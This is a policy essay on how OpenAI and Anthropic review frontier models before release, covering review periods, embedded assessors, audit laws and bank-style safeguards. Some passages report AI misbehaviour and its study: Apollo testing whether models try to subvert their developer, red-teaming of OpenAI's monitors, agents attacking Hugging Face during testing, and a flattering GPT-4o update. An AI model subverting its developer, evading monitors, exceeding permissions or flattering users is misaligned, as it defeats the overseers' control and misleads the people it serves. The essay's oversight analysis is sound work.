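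US policy concerns the government's testers. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the government can get up to 30 days' access to a model through a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

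The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still meet the terms of the order. TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order* reports that an early draft allowed up to 90 days and that technology companies wanted 14. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would comply.

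OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, and shared their details with the authorities, while the public launch was on hold at the government's request. The Commerce Department approved a broad launch after further government testing, and OpenAI scheduled it for July, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. Reuters also reported that the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its latest Fable and Mythos models, and had lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later.

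The executive order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, but a company that waits for a department's approval is acting as if it needed a licence. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Officials finalised the details in August but did not publish them (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and they were still secret in mid-October. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the scheme guarantees the testers any minimum time or requires the developer to freeze the model.

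The GPT-5.6 case shows that a leading developer can hold back a finished model for outside testing, but not that OpenAI's own reviewers used the delay to do more work. In December 2026, six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI safety agreed to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the reported milestones is a review period, though the standards would be an obvious place for one.

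### The cost of waiting

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly warned the president that even the voluntary order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. A binding 20-day period would slow developers more. A developer that observed it would always launch about four weeks later than it could have, which would give an advantage to any rival that ignored it.

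The review period would not necessarily reduce the number of releases. A company that finishes a model every two weeks could still release one every two weeks, each four weeks after completion, if it had enough reviewers to run two reviews at once. Whether a four-week delay is tolerable depends largely on whether competitors face it too, so the rule would be easier to adopt as a common standard than as one company's promise. A US standard would not address Sacks's point about Chinese developers, because it would not cover them.

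Limiting the rule to models near a capability threshold would make it less burdensome. The Code of Practice has lighter requirements for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, a model must score no higher on simple benchmarks than one already assessed as safe and have no known difference that would materially raise the risk. A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model might qualify. But a company that relied mainly on scores could approve an update like the one that made GPT-4o flattering.

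Some delays also harm safety. If the company withholds a model that finds software flaws, the people who repair those flaws lose a month of its help. The board committee could let selected defenders use such a model during the review, with limits on what they do with it.

Reviewers may also finish in eight days and spend the other twelve waiting, while nobody can use the model. Managers are more likely to give them other work for the first two weeks, so that the review is still rushed at the end. The company could guard against this by recording how many hours people spent on the review and how many runs they read. Letting reviewers end the period early would save time when the results were plainly good, but it would also give builders a reason to press them, as JPMorgan's trader pressed the bank's model reviewers. If a company allows early endings at all, it should require at least perhaps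 ten working days.

### Internal use while the clock runs

A review before public release does not address the risks from a model that the company's own staff are already using. The US scheme ties its timing to a model's release to trusted partners, and the EU code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, with lighter tests earlier. A long wait before release could increase internal risks, because employees would have exclusive access to a powerful new model for an extra month and strong reasons to use it.

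Banning internal use for 20 days would be safer, but reviewers would lose evidence such as the staff experience that Anthropic weighed most heavily for Claude Opus 5. A separate period of perhaps five working days before internal deployment would be a reasonable compromise. Reviewers could use those days to test the isolation and monitoring, and to look for the behaviour most dangerous inside a company, such as exceeding permissions or interfering with other software.

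Staff could then use the model until the longer review ended, provided the company logged every session and kept the model away from company security systems and the code that trains its successor. The developer would give up the most under the last restriction, since writing that code is among the most valuable things a new model can do for it. Without that restriction, reviewers might reject a model on day 20 after it had already written some of its successor's training code.

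## Embedded assessors and audit laws

A minimum review period would give reviewers more time, but they would still work for the company whose model they were checking. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access that outsiders normally lack. Assessors don't depend on the developer for promotion, but they do need its permission to return for later assessments.

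### Two pledges in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. His first proposed step was one Anthropic could take alone. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), assessors from METR or a similar group would get desks, badges, company computers and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk directly to employees and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

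Anthropic already published risk reports and system cards that ran to hundreds of pages. Amodei wanted to go further because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He compared his plan to bank supervision, in which a regulator's examiners work alongside the bank's employees. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

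Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

In private, both companies were more cautious. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites sources who said that the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, and that they feared assessors would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. By then, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

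### OpenAI's first phase

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length.

Apollo has the most precisely defined job. Its team of six will spend four months testing four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developer.
2. Strong tests do not provoke them to try.
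3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model planned subversion, its reasoning would reveal this.

Anthropic's sabotage reports made similar claims, but Anthropic argued for them itself before METR criticised them. Here an outsider does the original work.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, this one of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on its scope. The monitoring system probably has plenty of weaknesses to find. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had recently spent three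 weeks attacking the system and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some.

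This falls well short of what an employee can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why anyone was negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

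OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, and the access to training data and unreleased models is valuable. However, Altman had promised more two months earlier, and the reply does not explain why.

### Who chooses the witnesses

OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff they meet, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to more people, but OpenAI then knows whom they want to meet.

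An invented example shows what this could cost:

1. A developer has 200 reviewers, and managers have pressed ten of them to soften a finding.
2. Assessors who interview 20 reviewers at random have about a 66 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the ten. With 40 interviews, the chance is about 90 per cent.
3. If the developer draws up the list and none of the ten is on it, the chance is zero, however many interviews take place.

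The developer need not intend this. A manager who is asked for helpful people will probably suggest those who get on well with managers.

Apollo's rule on attestation is a further obstacle. Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

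The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, and it works fairly well for facts that leave records. If an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can ask for the logs. But if a reviewer says she dropped an objection because her manager was annoyed, there is probably no log, and OpenAI would have to attest that one of its own managers had silenced her. Apollo could avoid this if it could publish counts, such as "4 of 20 reviewers said they had withheld a concern", without OpenAI's confirmation.

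### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic came closer to keeping its promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk teams, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

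| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; OpenAI joins in before others can talk |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
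| Company's control over reports | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions, plus attestation of what staff say |
| Assessor's remedy in a dispute | Can publicly question a redaction | Can explain how a redaction or refusal limits its conclusions |

Under their reported terms, both schemes rely on publicity to resolve disputes and name no outside arbitrator. An assessor who loses a dispute can tell readers that something is missing but can't say what it is.

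Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and so far only METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it wants new evaluators to learn how its models work first. That is understandable, but it also gives new evaluators a reason to be agreeable until they move up a tier.

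"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic has some 5,300 employees, so each METR assessor would have to cover about 880 people's work. METR and Redwood had the same difficulty when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in, where there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

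### Payment, conflicts and the power to delay

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could withstand the financial consequences of offending a developer, but losing access to that developer's models would hurt it more.

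The other assessors have closer commercial ties to the industry. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but Zvi thought its work for OpenAI still looked a lot like contract work. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* shows that Apollo has tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo is also building a security tool to monitor AI agents, and AI developers would be natural customers.

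None of this shows that an assessor has softened a finding. Each report should still list such ties, and OpenAI has said that assessors should disclose their conflicts. Its rules also include cool-off periods, which make it harder for assessors to use an assessment to get hired by the company.

Reuters reported that the parties had discussed barring assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The restriction would protect secrets but leave an assessor dependent on a single developer for access.

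The best evidence that assessors depend on developers comes from the assessors themselves. OpenAI first planned the Hugging Face investigation as a two-day visit, but it took six days over three visits. The METR and Redwood researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

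Both companies invited their assessors voluntarily, and the reported terms don't oblige either company to renew the arrangement or allow an assessor to delay a release. An assessor who publishes in time can embarrass a company that ignores her, whereas a bank validator with real influence can keep a model out of use.

### Testing a model, auditing a process, and freedom to object

Testing a model shows what it can do or tends to do. An audit checks whether the company followed its own rules, for instance whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group saw results from the final checkpoint before leadership approved a release. Judging whether reviewers are free to object is a separate task that requires learning what happened to people who raised problems and what their colleagues decided not to say.

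Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at another. An auditor working from a checklist at JPMorgan in January 2012 would have found an approval and an action plan. She would have had to read emails or talk to the reviewers to learn about the pressure they were under.

OpenAI's first phase consists almost entirely of testing models and the systems that test or monitor them. As Zvi notes, none of the four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce may come closest in early 2027, with a planned follow-up of about eight weeks on how test results inform release decisions. At Anthropic, METR can publish assessments of the company's practices, which is much closer to an audit. METR can also more easily learn whether reviewers feel free to object, because staff don't need to be on an approved list to talk to it.

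### What the laws require

Legislators have mostly asked developers to describe their internal reviews, and they have only begun to ask outsiders to check them.

| Instrument | Force and date | What it adds to internal review |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties, which the EU has been able to enforce since August 2026 | Assigned responsibilities, a healthy risk culture, external model tests |
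| California SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Published governance practices, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Similar disclosure, with a state oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | A regular outside check |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills introduced in 2025 | Certification of developers and a register of auditors |
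| White House accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | Independent evaluation, with no stated method |

The EU Code covers all three tasks to some extent. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking the most serious risks. They must also have qualified outsiders test a model, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exemption is realistic because few qualified evaluators exist, but a company could abuse it by making little effort to search.

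The Code's examples of good risk culture include suitable incentives, enough independence for staff who assess risks, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. The surveys come closer than anything else in these instruments to measuring whether reviewers are free to object. However, the company can run the survey itself, and Anthropic's poll of 16 employees on Claude Opus 4.6 showed how much the answers depend on a question's wording. An embedded assessor could run the survey instead and publish the results.

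SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they govern safety work internally and how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. It sets no minimum for either, so a company could comply by honestly describing a weak process and then following it. The New York law takes a similar approach and places its oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Lawfare notes that both laws apply to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more.

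Without a regular audit, a state may learn only after an accident that a company broke its own rules. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of a culture that puts growth above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over emails and its managers to testify under oath, so this one could reveal more about how OpenAI treats its reviewers than any of the four assessments.

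The annual audits in Illinois's SB 315 would take place whether or not there had been an accident. They are suited to checking procedures, since an auditor can compare what a company promised with its records. Their value will depend on who picks the auditor. SB 813, as introduced, would have let California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. A developer that can choose among certifiers has a reason to choose a lenient one. AB 1405 addressed part of this problem with a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

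President Trump called the one-page White House accord "morally binding", but it doesn't specify how the companies should conduct independent reviews. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. A company can therefore claim progress on independent assessment without letting anyone audit its release process.

Anthropic supported the California, New York and Illinois bills, but Amodei later argued that transparency was no longer enough. According to The Decoder, he wants qualified third parties to test models for four kinds of risk, and a government agency that can block or withdraw dangerous models. His proposal would give outside findings the force that embedded assessors lack. In November, Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that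 Amodei regards these principles as a minimum and opposes letting federal law broadly override state AI laws.

### Protection for reviewers who speak up

Ordinary whistleblower law mostly covers illegal acts, as *A Right to Warn* complained in 2024. SB 53 goes further for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which includes most reviewers. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public even when the company has broken no law, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

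The company may not retaliate if she tells the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over her or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their officers and directors about reports at least every quarter. At OpenAI, this lets a reviewer's objection reach the board even if the chief executive does not pass it on.

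Embedded assessors are missing from the list of protected recipients, so a reviewer who confides in METR or Apollo can't rely on this protection, even if her employer has encouraged her to talk. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, which makes the omission look serious. A state could fix this by adding approved assessors to the list and requiring them to protect trade secrets.

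The threshold is also too high for most of a reviewer's work. She will rarely have reasonable cause to believe that an odd test result means catastrophe. More often she thinks it needs another week of study, and no whistleblower law protects her from the irritation this causes.

### Leaning on outsiders

Outside assessors could make internal reviewers less careful. Suppose a developer's reviewers catch 90 per cent of serious faults and assessors catch half of the rest. Together they miss 5 per cent. If the reviewers relax because METR will look at the model anyway, and catch only 75 per cent, the two groups miss 12.5 per cent, more than the 10 per cent the reviewers used to miss alone. The assessors reduce the number of missed faults only if the reviewers still catch more than 80 per cent.

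Executives might rely on outside assessors too. A chief executive who wants to overrule an internal reviewer could point out that the assessors raised no objection, even if they had studied a different training run or never asked about the reviewer's concern.

The internal reviewers and the embedded assessors could each record their conclusions before seeing the other group's. The developer would then know which faults only one group had found and whether its own reviewers were getting worse. The reviewers would also have a dated record of any objection they raised before the assessors arrived.

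## Which bank safeguards would transfer

The table rates nine cases at OpenAI and Anthropic on the three questions. For competence, "met" means the reviewers had the skill, time and access to find the important faults. No case scores better than "partly met" on incentives, because neither company has published rules that stop reviewers' pay from depending on its share price. Cases where staff objected or criticised anyway are rated "partly met".

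| Case | Competence | Incentives | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Unknown: the joint safety board did not review the test | Unknown, for the same reason | Not met: Microsoft went ahead without the board |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Partly met: skilled testers had one week | Partly met: staff complained about the schedule | Unknown: OpenAI held back some features, but did not say whether reviewers had asked for this |
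| o3, April 2025 | Partly met: some testers had only days, and METR used earlier checkpoints | Unknown: no reported objection inside the company | Unknown, for the same reason |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Partly met: testers sensed a fault but had no test for flattery | Partly met: they voiced their doubts | Not met: OpenAI launched the update anyway |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Partly met: reviewers could not measure autonomy properly | Unknown: no public record of dissent | Partly met: the High rating brought safeguards, but not the disputed ones |
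| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Met: reviewers distrusted a perfect score and built a new test | Unknown: no reviewer's advice is public | Partly met: strict limits followed the tests, but also the Hugging Face breach |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Met: staff found the fault before release | Partly met: researchers raised concerns | Met: OpenAI withheld the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Partly met: good access, but the model had outgrown many tests | Partly met: one team criticised the assessment, but key evidence came from staff with a stake | Unknown: no known objection to the release |
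| Anthropic's sabotage and risk reports, 2025 to 2026 | Partly met: internal critics missed an error that METR's questions exposed | Partly met: staff criticised the argument in writing | Partly met: criticism changed the reports, but no known release |

The reviewers mostly had the skill they needed. Where they fell short, they usually lacked time, access to the final model checkpoint, or a suitable test. The evidence on incentives is the thinnest, because public objections show that someone was willing to object, but outsiders cannot count the objections that reviewers kept to themselves.

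The two clear failures of influence and the only clear success all involve OpenAI's models. Anthropic has no clear case of either kind, partly because several of OpenAI's cases became known through leaks and newspaper investigations, which are more likely to reveal failures, while Anthropic published most of the evidence about its own reviews. Nobody has reported a case in which Anthropic's reviewers tried to stop a release, so their influence over releases is untested.

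OpenAI's ratings for influence improve over time. None of its four cases before 2026 is rated better than "unknown", and all three from 2026 are rated at least partly met. But three decisions are a small sample, and two of them followed the Hugging Face breach.

### Bank evidence on strong risk functions

Bank safeguards are only worth copying if they work in banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each company and year, they built an index of how strong and independent its risk management was, using six items:

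1. whether it had a chief risk officer
2. whether that person was an executive officer
3. whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
4. how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
5. whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in banking or finance
6. whether that committee met more often than the average one

The researchers set the index's weights using principal component analysis, a statistical method, so they did not have to decide which items mattered most. They compared the index with each company's tail risk, meaning the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7 per cent across the sample.

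Companies with a higher index before the 2008 crisis did better during it. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11 per cent lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Between 1995 and 2010, the figure was 5 or 13 per cent, depending on the statistical model. A 13 per cent reduction would lower the average fall on the worst days from 4.7 to about 4.1 per cent, which is useful but modest.

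Stronger risk management may not have caused the difference. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, and the link remained. But this comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that a bank became more cautious, and then both cut its risks and strengthened its controls.

To test for that, they predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. The link held again. This method works only if the other banks' changes were not connected to the bank's later risk in some other way, but banks of similar size may have faced similar pressures. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations are partly true and very hard to separate.

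The study also applies imperfectly to AI developers. Its index measures the standing of risk officers and directors but leaves out the validators who check models, and its measure of tail risk covers losses to shareholders, not harm to outsiders.

In the crisis years, banks' lower tail risk was associated mainly with an experienced and active board committee, not with the risk officer's relative pay. This makes Paul Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee mildly encouraging. However, banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks in the following years. This suggests that a scare does not guarantee lasting reform, and OpenAI's stricter habits since July 2026 may fade too.

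### Restrictions, exceptions and records

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes between problems that science has not settled, problems where established risk frameworks fit AI badly, and problems where companies have not done what everyone agrees on. Three bank safeguards face mostly the last kind of problem, so they transfer with little change.

The authority to restrict a model's use transfers well. An AI developer can restrict a model more precisely than a bank can, by switching off one tool, admitting only vetted customers or capping how long the model works unattended. OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra are an example. In a bank, risk-control staff should hold this authority, but at OpenAI the chief executive holds it.

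Reviewers' authority to block a model is harder to use at an AI developer that depends on one flagship model for its revenue. A large bank has many models, and JPMorgan could return to its old model in 2012. Keeping the previous model on sale helps, because the developer then loses only an improvement, rather than its whole product, if reviewers block the new one.

Expiring exceptions also transfer, but a developer should decide in advance what happens if the deadline passes with the work unfinished. If the model stays in use, executives can make a temporary exception permanent by doing nothing. The restricted feature should therefore switch off automatically on the expiry date unless someone with authority signs a new exception.

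The third safeguard is an inventory of all models. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to include models still under development and those recently retired. For each model, banks were to record the people responsible, past and planned validations, and how long they expected the model to remain valid.

An AI developer's record would need an entry for every checkpoint that anyone outside the training team can use, including versions without safeguards. Each entry would show where the checkpoint runs and which filters are on. Anthropic's biological weapons filters were missing from its contractor platforms for eleven months. Such a record might have exposed the gap much sooner if someone had regularly compared it with the live systems. Software could create most of the entries, since people updating the record by hand would soon fall behind.

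The full record would have to stay confidential because it would help a thief find the least protected copy. The board and outside assessors could still see it.

### Separation, timing and pay

Four other safeguards would transfer with larger changes.

Separating validators from builders is difficult because so few people have the skills, and because safety staff often design the safeguards that they or their close colleagues later assess. A bank validator checks someone else's formula, but at an AI developer the best person to judge whether a filter blocks dangerous questions may be a virus specialist who helped build it, and who therefore counts as a builder whatever her job title.

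The company could therefore separate people by task. With three such specialists, one could design the filter, another could try to get around it, and the third could judge the results. They would probably swap roles for the next model, so each would have some reason to go easy on a colleague who might later judge her work. An outsider could take the third role instead. The 2011 bank guidance allowed banks to hire outside validators if someone inside could understand and evaluate their work. But with so few specialists available, the same outsiders might advise several competing developers.

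Validation before first use has to start much earlier than in a bank. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, available inside the company at least six weeks before announcing it.

A value-at-risk formula can cause a loss only once someone trades on its output, so a bank can validate it safely before use. An AI agent can do harm while it is being tested, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, so even a review just before internal deployment can come too late. Some review must come before the tests and cover the isolation, the monitoring and the tasks the model will receive. A full review before training is impossible because the model does not yet exist. The bank's single checkpoint before use therefore becomes a series of smaller ones,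 each covering what the model will next be allowed to do.

Periodic revalidation transfers too, but a yearly cycle is far too slow. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a major model release roughly every 110 days, so a yearly review could come after the model had been replaced.

Krishan Sharma, who manages model risk at Citigroup, argues in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) that the 2011 guidance assumes a bank's model stays stable between reviews, but an AI agent may adapt in that time. He would add continuous monitoring and controls on use. A released AI model's parameters may well stay fixed, but people give it new tools and find new ways around its safeguards.

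Events would be better triggers for retesting than dates. A developer could repeat the relevant tests whenever someone defeats a safeguard, a product team adds a tool, or a better scaffold greatly improves the model's results, as one did for Claude Opus 4.6. A review every three months would catch gradual changes that don't trigger a retest.

The principle of rewarding good reviews transfers, but bank pay rules would need to be stricter because they let control staff hold the company's shares. A developer that pays its reviewers in cash instead should not pay them less, since that might weaken their influence. Ellul and Yerramilli treat a risk officer's place among the top earners as a sign of power.

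### Three lines of defence and internal audit

Many banks divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, proposed a version for AI companies:

- The first line consists of the researchers and product managers who build models. They also manage the risks that their work creates.
- Risk, legal and compliance staff form the second line. They advise the builders, and they also monitor and challenge them.
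- Internal audit is the third line. It checks the work of the other two and reports directly to the board.

Release reviewers do second-line work. Schuett was wary of giving this role to existing technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely think of themselves as responsible for managing risk. He suggested that AI laboratories either set up a risk team or give the task to named people in other teams. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead relied heavily on safety researchers. They bring more technical skill, but a team may have to choose between its research and its reviews when both are urgent.

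The model's popularity is little evidence that it works. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88 per cent had adopted it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He cites some favourable evidence on internal audit alone. In one study of German multinationals, for example, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. Perceptions are weak evidence, and Schuett warned that findings from other industries may not apply to AI.

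Critics of the model in finance have found that second-line staff may be too close to the people making money, lack the skill to challenge them, or fail to notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Dividing the work can also leave nobody responsible. Schuett accepts these points but thinks they are reasons to set up the lines carefully rather than abandon them.

Internal audit is the safeguard that AI developers most clearly lacked. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, found no frontier developer that seemed to have it, although he relied on public information and last revised the article in 2024. An internal auditor would check whether the company had chosen the right safety tests, whether it followed its safety framework, and how far the board could trust what executives told it, but she would not repeat the reviewers' tests.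 Part-time directors depend on executives for information, so they need someone inside the company who doesn't work for those executives.

Worried employees could also go to the auditor. She can hear confidential details because she works for the company, and she can take a complaint to the board. If Tomek Korbak's account of his dismissal from OpenAI is right, this would probably be safer for the employee than confiding in an outside assessor.

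Internal audit transfers with changes, mainly because few people know both auditing and AI. Gomez and colleagues suggest how to manage this by dividing audits into three levels:

| Level | What the auditor checks | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Capability tests, filters and refusals | Quickly | High |
| System | Access, monitoring, security and response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
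| Governance | Who decides, who can object and how overrides work | Slowly | Low |

A developer could sensibly start by auditing its governance. An ordinary auditor doesn't need to know how to train a model to find out whether the Safety Advisory Group saw results for the final checkpoint, or how often leadership rejected its advice. For model-level audits, Gomez and colleagues favour flexible arrangements in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists.

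The EU's Code of Practice already requires companies that sign it to report the results of checks on their risk management to the board or an equivalent body, though they don't have to use internal audit. Anthropic's stock market listing may also encourage it to set up an audit team, since most listed companies have one. But Schuett found in 2022 that audit teams at big technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society, so a new team could spend its first years reviewing financial accounts.

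Senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and people in other industries complain that auditors step in too late. Audits also cause delay. Schuett thinks that an audit of GPT-4's risk assessment could have added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent on it. But haste can be expensive too. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration.

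### Failures too rare to count

Comparing predictions with outcomes is the bank safeguard that transfers worst. A bank can test a daily value-at-risk model within a year by counting the days when losses exceed the model's estimate, but an AI developer has no similar way to test its estimate that a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening.

1. Suppose the true chance is 1 in 100 for each release, ten times the company's estimate.
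2. After ten releases, the chance of having seen no catastrophe is still about 90 per cent. If the company's estimate were right, it would be 99 per cent. A clean record hardly distinguishes the two.
3. The company would need 299 releases without a catastrophe to rule out a rate of 1 in 100 at the 95 per cent confidence level.
4. At one release every 110 days, that would take about 90 years.

The calculation also assumes that every release is equally dangerous. Newer models are more capable, so a clean record for old ones is even weaker evidence that the next one will be safe.

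Smaller failures offer a partial substitute. The 2011 guidance similarly called for "early warning" measures soon after a bank began using a model that forecast many years ahead. Before a release, an AI reviewer could predict how often the model will exceed its permissions. Suppose she predicts 1 session in 10,000 and monitoring finds 8 in 10,000. Her tests understated the rate by a factor of eight, so the company should trust her other estimates less until she knows why, although the result does not mean that a catastrophe is near.

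Schuett suggests that internal auditors try to predict later test results from earlier ones, which would help to show how far tests generalise. This method does not work for every danger. Someone who uses a model to help make a biological weapon may cause no minor failures beforehand, and the company may not recognise his questions as part of a plan. For such risks, reviewers have to rely on arguments and experiments whose conclusions nobody can check against a long record. They should therefore widen the ranges of their estimates, and a second team should try to refute their arguments before anyone relies on them.

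### Harm outside the firm

Bank guidance treats a bad model mainly as a danger to the bank. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences and tells banks to judge a model's importance partly by measures such as portfolio size. An AI developer that copied this would focus most on the models that earned it the most money. But a model with few users could still help one of them cause a disaster, so the developer would have to rank models by possible harm to outsiders.

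Under the 2011 guidance, banks could also hold extra capital against losses from faulty models. An AI developer could set money aside for lawsuits, but that money would not make up for thousands of deaths.

Banks are partly similar, because their failures can also hurt taxpayers and depositors. Ellul and Yerramilli point out that deposit insurance and the expectation of a government rescue give lenders less reason to restrain a bank. Public supervision is partly a response to this problem. Harm from AI could spread much further beyond the company that caused it than harm from a bank failure.

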